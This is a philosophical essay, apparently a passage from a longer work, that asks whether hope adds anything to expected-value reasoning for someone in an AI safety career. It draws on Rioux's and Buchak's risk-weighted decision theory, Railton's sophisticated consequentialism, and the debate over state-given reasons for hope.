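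## Hope as a willingness to take long odds

Routines and review dates help a person carry out a decision already made. The philosopher Catherine Rioux thinks hope can also change which decision is rational, even if the person's beliefs and desires stay the same. If Rioux is right, premise 1 of the redundancy argument is false, because probabilities and values don't by themselves determine what a person should do.

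### Why one novelist continues

Rioux argues from the example of two novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have equal desires and equally poor odds. Both have turned down paid work for two years to write. Jules now looks for a job, while Gabriel revises his manuscript and sends it out again. Rioux thinks both choices can be rational.

Another of Rioux's examples weakens the obvious reply that Gabriel must want it more. Tony and Emily's son disappeared on a family holiday eight years ago. Tony is still searching for him, but Emily has stopped. Both presumably want the boy back as much as a parent can want anything, so it is hard to believe that Tony keeps searching because he wants it more.

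Rioux thinks the difference lies in how people balance choosing something that might go very well against choosing something that will very probably go fairly well. If Gabriel carries on, he has a small chance of the life he wants and a large chance of ending up poor and out of work. Jules will probably get a job that is duller than writing novels but better than failing at it. Both men know this, and Rioux argues they still have to decide how much the best case should count. Gabriel gives it more weight because he attends to how good success would be rather than how unlikely it is. She leaves open whether his attention causes this weighting or simply consists in it.

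Calhoun considered a similar account of hope and rejected it because someone focused on the outcome she hopes for might miss evidence that she should quit. Rioux replies that a person can think about the odds less than she otherwise would and still notice when they change, but admits that this balance is hard to keep. The junior alignment researchers who gave one doubtful assumption after another a 70% chance seem to illustrate the difficulty.

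### Replacing *p* with *r*(*p*)

Rioux uses *risk-weighted expected utility* to show that Gabriel's weighting can be rational. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this theory as an alternative to maximising expected value. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she illustrates it with a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up job has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, very slightly higher than the stable job's.

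The same sum can be done in steps, starting from the worst outcome. The start-up is certain to be worth at least 1. There is an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1:

1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01

Expected value gives each step a weight equal to its probability. Buchak lets people use other weights. Each person has a *risk function*, *r*, which turns the probability of doing at least that well into the weight it gets in the decision. An impossible gain must get a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1, and a likelier gain can't get less weight than a less likely one. For outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, ranked from worst to best, with *u* for how much the person values each of them, the value of the gamble is

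*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(P(at least *x*₂)) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + *r*(P(at least *x*₃)) × [*u*(*x*₃) − *u*(*x*₂)] + …

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the calculation gives ordinary expected value, and the person is *risk-neutral*. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which lowers the weight on the 30% chance to 0.09. She values the start-up at 3.10 and takes the stable job. A *risk-inclined* person might have *r*(*p*) = √*p*, which raises the weight to about 0.55. He values the start-up at 4.88 and joins it.

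This weight reflects Gabriel's attitude to risk, not a belief about the odds. The economist John Quiggin has a theory with much the same mathematics in which the weights do represent optimistic or pessimistic beliefs. If that reading were right, hope would be the distortion that premise 4 describes. The two readings differ on how Gabriel would value a bet against his own success. Suppose he has a 5% chance of success and someone offers him a bet that pays 100 if he fails. If he were an optimist who believed his chance was 22%, he would value the bet at only 78. If he is risk-inclined, he values it at √0.95 × 100, or about 97, because he gives extra weight to whatever good outcome is on offer.

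The weight does not reflect a stronger desire either. Gabriel and Jules differ only when success is uncertain. If a publisher offered each of them a guaranteed contract for a fee, they would be willing to pay the same amount, because everyone gives a certain gain a weight of 1.

### The safe career and the long shot

Suppose a safe career is worth 10, and a riskier one has a 5% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The riskier career has an expected value of 5, so a risk-neutral person declines it. A risk-inclined person who weights the outcome by the square root of its probability values it at √0.05 × 100, or about 22, and accepts. Hope, as Rioux understands it, therefore changes which choice is rational in this case.

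Larger prizes give a different pattern.

| Prize, at a 5% chance | Risk-inclined, √*p* | Risk-neutral, *p* | Cautious, *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22: accept | 5: decline | 0.25: decline |
| 1,000 | 224: accept | 50: accept | 2.5: decline |
| 10,000 | 2,236: accept | 500: accept | 25: accept |

When the prize is 1,000, the risk-neutral person accepts without any hope, so becoming hopeful would change nothing. The cautious person still declines. She agrees with the risk-neutral person about the odds and the value of the prize, and on Buchak's theory she is no less rational. The redundancy argument therefore works for a risk-neutral person facing a large enough stake but not for the cautious one, because Premise 1 assumes that everyone ought to be risk-neutral.

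She could change her mind and still be less willing to take risks than Gabriel. If her risk function were *p* raised to the power 1.5 instead of 2, she would value the chance of winning 1,000 at about 11 and accept, though she would still be more cautious than a risk-neutral person. A little more attention to the prize might be enough to cause that change. Even with her current attitude to risk, she would accept if the prize were above 4,000.

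Hope has limits on this account. With a prize of 100, the cautious person needs about a 32% chance of success before she will give up the safe career, and the risk-neutral person needs 10%. The risk-inclined person needs only 1%, but he too should decline if the chance is lower. Rioux accepts that when the odds are very low, giving up is often the better choice even for a hopeful person. She also thinks a weighting is unreasonable if it defeats the other things someone cares about, as when Gabriel's rewriting leaves no room for the balanced life he also wants. Buchak rules out the extreme case, in which any chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 1. Someone who used that weighting would be indifferent between almost all gambles, because nearly every act has some chance of turning out wonderfully.

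### A career at 2% survival, reweighted

On expected value, the one-in-ten-million increase in the chance of survival from the researcher's career is worth 800 lives whether survival is likely or unlikely. Under risk weighting, its value is determined by the change in *r*(*p*), which depends on the starting probability of survival, *p*. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², the increase is multiplied by 2*p*, and if *r*(*p*) is √*p*, it is divided by 2√*p*.

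| Chance of survival now | Cautious, *p*² | Risk-neutral, *p* | Risk-inclined, √*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 lives | 800 lives | about 2,800 lives |
| 50% | 800 lives | 800 lives | about 570 lives |
| 90% | 1,440 lives | 800 lives | about 420 lives |

If survival is likely, say 90%, safety work resembles insurance against a rare disaster, and a cautious person values it more than a risk-neutral person does. If survival is unlikely, the work is more like a lottery ticket, and a cautious person values it much less than a risk-neutral person does. Risk-inclined people value the work less in the first case and more in the second. So a willingness to take long odds strengthens the case for safety work only for people who think survival is unlikely.

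For a cautious pessimist, premise 2 now looks doubtful. At the 2019 price of bednets, saving 32 children costs about $119,000. If she allows, as before, for the years that extinction would take from those children, she has to save about 96 to match her career in safety work, which would cost $8,900 a year for forty years. Many professionals could afford that in a better-paid job. But if she also counts future people equally, each further thousand years of human history adds about 550 lives, even on her cautious weighting. A high earner who could save 2,000 children should still choose safety work, provided humanity lasts about another 3,600 years. Her caution reverses the conclusion only if she gives future generations little or no weight.

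These figures come from applying the risk function to humanity's chance of survival. If she applied it to the chance that she personally makes the difference, her career would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of a life to her on the cautious function and about 2.5 million lives on the risk-inclined one. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* draws this distinction between people who want to avoid the worst states of the world and people who want to avoid doing no good themselves. Someone who cares how the world goes should use humanity's chance of survival, as the example of the trapped miners suggested. Hope then makes the work about three and a half times as valuable, which could settle a close decision but can't justify a project that hardly changes the odds.

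### Changing one's mind at a predictable moment

The standard objection to theories like Buchak's is that they lead people to make inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a risk-inclined woman has an even chance of getting a job worth 100. If she doesn't get it, she will choose between the safe career worth 10 and the 5% chance of 100. Before she hears about the job, she compares her plans:

Safe career if rejected: 10 + (√0.5 × 90) = 73.6

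Long shot if rejected: √0.525 × 100 = 72.5

She prefers the safe fallback, so she gives up half a unit to reserve it. After the rejection, the long shot is worth 22 to her and the safe career 10, so she gives up another unit to cancel the reservation. However things turn out, she has less than if she had taken the long shot without giving up anything. A risk-neutral person would avoid this loss, because he would prefer the safe career both before and after the rejection.

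She gets into trouble because the job, which is equally likely under either plan, affects how she ranks them. That violates the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which tells people to ignore whatever their choice can't change. Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that people who violate it can follow one strategy when another would have turned out better in every possible case.

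One reply is that she should look ahead. The course chapter *Risk* calls it *myopic* to treat each choice as if it were the last, and *sophisticated* to take one's own later choices into account. If she foresees that she will cancel the reservation, she won't pay for it, so she loses no money but has to settle for the plan she ranked lower. Another reply is that she could resolve to take the safe career and keep to it. But when the time comes, she must either act against her preference or give it up. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends the axioms behind expected value, rejects both replies. Holton's defence of resolutions doesn't help much here, because it is meant for people whose judgement changes under temptation, and this woman's judgement would reverse even if she were a perfect reasoner.

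Buchak maintains that her critics' arguments fail, but she grants that they reveal some drawbacks of the theory. That seems fair. A risk-inclined person can avoid being exploited by looking ahead, but her earlier and later judgements still conflict. People who find that conflict irrational have a good reason to accept premise 1. They need such a reason, because the idea that a person should care about probabilities and values doesn't by itself imply that she should weight every gain by its exact probability.

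### Taking risks for other people

Unlike Gabriel, who is gambling with his own life, a safety researcher is mostly choosing on behalf of others. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that choosing for others calls for caution. Her example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk. If heat left him in agony, the chance that he had a spasm would be a poor excuse. She concludes that, in general, we should choose for strangers as if they had the most cautious attitude to risk that is reasonable.

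That attitude can be very cautious. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If the risk function is a power of *p*, the exponent is then about 2.6. With that exponent, the researcher's career at 2% survival would be worth about four lives.

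Buchak's principle fits the shoulder example better than it fits safety work. Heat might leave the acquaintance worse off, and he could complain about it. If safety research raises everyone's chance of survival and doesn't risk doing harm, it gives nobody alive a worse gamble, so even the most cautious person has no reason to object. But the children she would have saved by donating could complain. Their claim is strong on Buchak's view, because they lose a nearly certain benefit so that others can have a slightly better chance.

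Mogensen argues that the principle may not apply to people not yet born, because applying it means considering how a gamble looks to each person it affects, and someone who exists only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the outcome where it doesn't. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that enough caution about future people sometimes favours ending humanity sooner, since the long-run future might go terribly. He expects many readers to reject one of the argument's assumptions because it leads to this conclusion, but he doesn't take a side himself. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that a cautious person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to prevent future people from existing to face them.

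Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, disagrees with Buchak. He accepts that people may be risk-averse about their own lives but thinks they should maximise expected welfare when other people's welfare is at stake. That would restore premise 1 for altruistic work, but it would also leave no role for hope, since a person who must be risk-neutral on others' behalf can't give extra weight to the best case. Buchak's default also rules out this extra weight, because it favours caution. Rioux's kind of hope could therefore justify safety work only if people may use their own risk attitudes when choosing for strangers, a possibility that *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) raises, or if the strangers would want to take long odds.

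### Whether a risk attitude is hope

Someone might have the risk function √*p* and feel nothing. A professional gambler who likes long shots could accept the 5% chance of 100 as readily as Gabriel does, without picturing success or caring much about it beyond the money. Rioux would say that the gambler lacks the pattern of attention that produces Gabriel's weighting. But the choice is rational because of the weighting, so if the gambler has it too, Gabriel's attention explains how he came to have that weighting but does not further justify his choice.

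People can also hope without taking risks. Rioux's survey of theories of hope discusses *recalcitrant* hopes, which people have but refuse to act on, such as the hope of getting back together with an abusive former partner. Critics have used these hopes against Pettit's account, arguing that he confuses hoping with one way of handling a hope. They also pose a difficulty for Rioux, because a woman can long for a reconciliation, keep picturing it, and still give the best case no extra weight when she decides whether to call. Willingness to take long odds is therefore at most something that often accompanies hope.

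Hope is also about something in particular, while a risk attitude might apply to everything. Buchak first assumed that each person has one risk function for all decisions, which would make Gabriel as willing to take risks with his health insurance as with his novel. Rioux thinks the theory should let risk attitudes vary, since people focus on the prize in some parts of life and on the odds in others. That is more realistic, but it makes it harder for the researcher to compare safety work with giving to charity. If she is hopeful about one and cautious about the other, the result depends on which attitude she uses to compare them, and the theory has no rule for choosing between the two attitudes.

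The part of Rioux's account that matters most for AI safety is her restriction to *practical hope*, Calhoun's notion of hope for success through one's own efforts. She thinks only this kind of hope can shift the weights. Bess's hope that the drug will work can help her live well, but it doesn't change how she should choose between gambles. A single researcher's hope that humanity survives is much closer to Bess's hope than to Gabriel's, because nearly everything that determines the outcome is outside her control. She can have practical hope for a method she is developing, and that might make it rational for her to choose a bold research project over a safe one. But it wouldn't give extra weight to humanity's survival, which the case for her career depends on.

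## Whether the calculation itself recommends hoping

Rioux wanted hope to change how much weight a person gives to the odds. A less ambitious defence of hope doesn't change those weights. If hope keeps a researcher at work for longer, an expected-value calculation should count the extra years like any other effect of hoping. Hoping might then have the higher expected value, and the two sides would have less to disagree about.

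Moellendorf (2020), in *Hope and Reasons*, uses the term "service conception" for the idea that hope can help a person do what the calculation favours. He imagines a choice between a bold action and a safe one. The bold action has a 30% chance of bringing benefits of 100, and its opportunity cost, the good a person gives up by choosing it, is 20. The safe action has a 70% chance of bringing benefits of 20, at an opportunity cost of 2. Moellendorf subtracts each opportunity cost from the benefit and multiplies by the chance of success, getting 24 for the bold action and 12.6 for the safe one. Someone might still shrink from the bold action because it will probably fail, and hope can help her take it.

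His sums treat the opportunity cost as something a person loses only if she succeeds. Usually she loses it either way, and then the order reverses:

Bold action: (0.3 × 100) − 20 = 10

Safe action: (0.7 × 20) − 2 = 12

In this case, hope that led her to take the bold action would make things worse. The service conception therefore works only if the calculation is right before hope comes in, because hope motivates bad choices as readily as good ones.

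### Judging by a standard without deciding by it

The idea that a calculation might recommend something other than calculating is old in ethics. According to act-utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Critics objected that trying to apply the theory would lead to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory can be correct about what makes acts right and still be a poor guide to making decisions.

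In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) shows that deliberating about the best act can prevent a person from doing it. A tightrope walker has excellent reasons to keep his concentration, but he will lose it if he reflects on them. A timid employee who deserves a raise knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for one. In some emergencies, anyone who stops to compare the outcomes will act too late. Deliberation could also go on forever, since a person who must calculate how long to deliberate must first calculate how long to spend on that calculation. Railton proposes developing habits that give more time to some decisions and less to others. He writes mostly about actual outcomes, but he notes that the same arguments apply to expected value.

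Railton uses the term *sophisticated consequentialist* for someone who aims at the best outcomes without insisting on any one way of deciding. Such a person can act out of love, loyalty or interest in a problem, provided she would live differently if she thought her way of living was not for the best. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition. His example is Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies, in part, that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

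Expected value could likewise justify a career in safety research while curiosity, friendship or hope motivates the researcher from day to day. Premise 1 of the redundancy argument concerns what makes the work worth doing. It doesn't require her to multiply eight billion lives by one in ten million every morning, and if doing so doesn't motivate her, she has an expected-value reason not to bother. The distinction between justification and motive therefore protects premise 1 from the complaint that nobody can live by arithmetic. But it doesn't protect premise 3, the claim that the judgement can keep her going, because if expected-value reasoning leads her to look for another motive, she may need one.

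### A break-even point for hope

Suppose a researcher would do two good years of safety work without hope and then leave. With hope she would stay for five years, but she would choose her projects less well. If each hopeful year is worth a fraction *q* of a good year, hope pays when

5 × *q* > 2, or *q* > 0.4

Her hopeful years have to be at least 40% as useful as her clear-eyed ones for hope to break even. The threshold is that low because it assumes she would do nothing useful after leaving. The researcher in the worked example saves 20 expected lives a year. If she could save five a year elsewhere by donating about $18,500 for bednets at the 2019 price, each year after leaving would be worth a quarter of a good year in safety. Leaving after two years would then be worth 2 + (3 × 0.25) = 2.75 good years, and her hopeful years would have to be 55% as useful as her clear-eyed ones.

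The result also depends on how long hope keeps her in the field.

| Years she stays with hope, instead of two | Usefulness needed if she would do nothing else | Usefulness needed if other work is worth a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 91% | 93% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 40% | 55% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |

In the climate experiments, attempts to raise hope had small average effects on engagement. The experiments didn't measure effects on careers, but if those are also small, the first row may be the realistic one. Hoping would then be worthwhile only if it did almost no damage to her judgement.

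Choosing projects poorly is the most serious danger, because some projects do harm. If seven in ten of her hopeful projects are as good as her best work and the other three do equal damage, *q* is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and the three extra years have gained nothing. Neglecting fallback plans can be nearly as bad. The team that dropped its fallback to concentrate on the deception detector kept only 43% of its chance of preventing a disaster. Moellendorf describes a political version of this mistake, in which an activist turns down modest reforms because they would distract from a far better but far less likely change.

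The effect of disappointment is harder to estimate. Any disappointment at extinction would be brief, so the setbacks that matter here are earlier ones, such as a failed method or a collapsed treaty. If the researcher loses six months of useful work to one of these setbacks, her five years have to produce 2.5 good years' worth, and the break-even point rises from 40% to 50%.

As Milona recounts, the philosopher Luc Bovens answers the worry about disappointment by pointing out that hope can make the hoped-for outcome more likely, as when a job-seeker who hopes for work sends more applications. He also thinks hope has value apart from its results, partly because it is pleasant to imagine getting what one wants. That pleasure also counts in the calculation, but it is too small next to 800 expected lives to decide the result.

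She has to guess all these numbers, including how long she would last without hope, and discouraged people may be bad at guessing that. The example is more useful for showing what to watch. She has reason to keep hoping if hope is adding years and her choice of projects holds up under review, but not if she would work just as long without it and her projects are getting worse.

### Hoping because it is useful

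Even if hoping has the higher expected value, that might be the wrong sort of reason to hope. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but Kant would be no more correct. Similarly, if a demon would spare humanity only if the researcher despaired, despair would have the higher expected value.

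Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, gives a simpler case. The butler's desire for revenge is a reason to believe he is guilty. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are a terrible liar. Believing in his guilt would save your life. That benefit also counts in favour of believing it, but has no bearing on whether he did it. Derek Parfit called reasons of the first kind *object-given*, since they concern what the attitude is about, and the second kind *state-given*, since they concern the benefits of being in that state of mind.

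Fritz applies this to hope in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*. A reward for hoping can make hope useful, or even the emotion a person has most reason to feel, but it can't make hope *fitting*, meaning appropriate to its object. The researcher's three extra years are a reward of this kind, and they don't make survival more likely or better.

Her hope might be fitting for other reasons. Fritz thinks it can be fitting to hope that an aunt's cancer treatment will work even when the odds are well below 50%. On evidence, he requires that it be rational to suspend judgement, which he takes to mean having a degree of confidence between disbelief and belief. A baseball fan who has confirmed that his team is out of the playoffs does not meet this condition. A researcher who puts extinction at 98% might not meet it either, if anything above 95% counts as belief. But Fritz allows that the threshold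 may vary with the stakes and the kind of evidence, and an estimate about a technology with no precedent leaves more room for doubt than the final standings do.

The usual way to preserve state-given reasons is to treat them as reasons for something other than the attitude itself. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, defends the view that some so-called reasons for an attitude are really reasons for wanting or trying to have it. That is enough for the reconciling position, which requires only that expected value recommend an action, such as trying to become more hopeful.

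The benefits of hoping may even be direct reasons to hope. Hieronymi points out that usefulness seems to be the proper kind of reason for some attitudes, such as imagining. If someone asks you to imagine there is no heaven, the request is a good reason to do it, and evidence about heaven is irrelevant. The researcher already wants survival and thinks it possible. If she adds only a habit of attending to that possibility and picturing it, the habit's benefits bear directly on whether to adopt it. Adrienne Martin holds a similar view, according to Rioux, that practical norms alone govern the shift of emphasis from an outcome's improbability to its possibility. Bess may need her hope to hold her life together, while Alan may do better to save his energy for preparing to die. But if hope is an emotion, as Döring thinks, the researcher can't produce it just by deciding to and has to work indirectly.

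She has several indirect methods. One draws on Andrew Chignell's account of hope, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his view, a hopeful person is disposed to focus on an outcome as possible and a despairing person to focus on it as improbable, so she could spend less time on forecasts and more on what a surviving world would have had to get right. Milona notes that people often start to hope when they see a route to what they want, so she could also spend time with colleagues who are working on different routes. Visible progress may help too, since in the psychologist Charles Snyder's theory, a sense of having met one's goals is one of the two main sources of hope.

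These methods also have drawbacks. If she spends half a day a week on them, a tenth of her working time, the break-even point in the five-year example rises from 40% to 44%. Wanting visible progress could lead her to favour projects that produce quick results. Hopeful colleagues could lift her spirits but also make her more optimistic about the odds without any new evidence.

Even if every method of cultivating hope works, the redundancy argument's claim about justification still stands, because the case for cultivating hope assumes that more years of her work would be worth having.

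### Whether hope works once she sees it as a tool

Some helpful states of mind depend on ignorance. A person who takes a sugar pill for a headache may get less relief after reading the label, and a researcher who knows she cultivated hope to improve her output might similarly find it hollow.

Railton's tennis player suggests otherwise. He is so obsessed with winning that he plays below his best, and a professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. Over time he comes to love playing for its own sake, and he plays better. He does not deceive himself. He still wants to win, he knows why he changed, and he would have abandoned the new approach if his game had not improved. But he can't keep telling himself on court that winning is all he cares about, because that is the habit he set out to break.

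The researcher can be equally open with herself, since a habit of attention doesn't depend on a false belief. It may help that her hope and her calculation have the same object. *V* is the value of people surviving, and when she pictures her niece grown up, she is thinking about one of those people. *The Alienation Objection* calls this kind of reply to critics of utilitarianism the subsumption strategy, which holds that direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian motive and needn't compete with it. Bovens goes further and holds that thinking about another person's well-being is part of loving them. Someone who began picturing her niece's future as an exercise could easily forget that she was doing an exercise.

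In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue against Railton that changing a person's motives isn't enough. A sophisticated consequentialist may spend time with a friend out of pure affection, but he would end the friendship if it stopped being for the best, and they think this condition makes it a different kind of relationship. The parallel worry is that a hope someone would discard as soon as it stopped being useful is not much of a hope.

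This objection has less force against hope than against friendship. A friend can fairly resent learning that the friendship depends on its contribution to the general good, because friendship is supposed to be about the friend. The researcher hopes that humanity will survive, and she holds that hope on the condition that it helps humanity survive. If she gave it up because it was harming her work, she would still be acting for the sake of humanity's survival.

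The practical danger is that she will ask on every bad day whether her hope is helping, and so put it in doubt when she most needs it. Railton says of commitments that "contingency is not expendability", and that the ones that shape a life can't be open to constant second-guessing. She could ask the question only when she reviews her projects. Between reviews her hope will sometimes mislead her, and Railton accepts that good dispositions in general sometimes do this. In his example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife when she is low, although the fare could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing but may still be right to have the character that leads him to do it, since a less devoted Juan might do less good over a lifetime. A hopeful researcher may likewise give a failing project one more month than it deserves. The extra month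 is a mistake in expected-value terms, but the disposition that caused it can still be worth having.

If hope survives this sort of scrutiny, someone who would leave without it needs it in addition to the calculation, which can justify her third, fourth and fifth years of work but can't make her stay for them.

### Useful but replaceable

Expected-value reasoning favors the best available policy, so hoping has to be better than every alternative, not just giving up. Suppose that a fixed routine and good colleagues would keep the same researcher at work for four years at 90% of her best. That is worth 3.6 good years, while five hopeful years at 60% are worth only 3. Hope would pass the break-even test, but it would be the better policy only if her hopeful years were more than 72% as useful as her best ones.

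Moellendorf reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what hope does for people. Hope can keep anxiety away, but so can the Stoic habit of accepting whatever happens. It can also hold a political movement together when its members are tempted to drop out, but so can solidarity or a sense of duty. He concludes that hope is sometimes permissible but never required, except perhaps as a remedy for someone who can't otherwise bring herself to do what she has reason to do.

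Some substitutes for hope don't suit a safety researcher. Epictetus advised people to wish for events to happen as they do happen. A researcher who applied that advice to extinction would stop wanting humanity to survive, which is the desire that gives her work its point. She could accept her own fear, or a failed experiment, without giving up that desire.

Solidarity and duty fit better, though she needs them less than Moellendorf suggests. He uses the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the problem of working together. Two prisoners get one year each if neither confesses and five each if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years. But the dilemma depends on each man counting only his own sentence. If they care about the total, staying silent cuts it from ten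 years to two when the other man is silent and leaves it at ten when he confesses, so neither has any reason to confess. A researcher who counts everyone's lives is like the prisoners who care about the total, so she still has a reason to contribute when others drop out.

The strongest case for calling hope irreplaceable comes from Claudia Blöser and Titus Stahl, who argue that some hopes are *fundamental*, meaning that they partly make up a person's identity. On this view, which Milona finds persuasive, someone who has built her life around relieving hunger has reason to keep hoping to relieve it even if the hope doesn't help her do so, because losing it would mean giving up part of herself. Something else with the same effect on her output couldn't replace that hope. Milona also describes Vedran Smailović, a cellist who played in a ruined marketplace for twenty-two days during the siege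 of Sarajevo. He knew that his playing was unlikely to bring peace, but the philosopher Lee-Ann Chae thinks it had value anyway, because music in the marketplace is part of what peace would be like.

Most safety research has no value of that kind. Testing a detector for deceptive AI is not itself an example of the good future, and it has mostly failed if it doesn't improve the odds of that future. Fundamental hope is therefore a reason for some people to stay hopeful, but it can't replace the calculation as a reason to do the work. It does affect whether something else can replace hope. A researcher who sees herself as working for humanity's survival might lose more than a pleasant feeling if she tried to rely on a timetable instead of hope, and she might well leave. Hope would be irreplaceable for her, though a colleague who is content with the timetable could do the same job without it.
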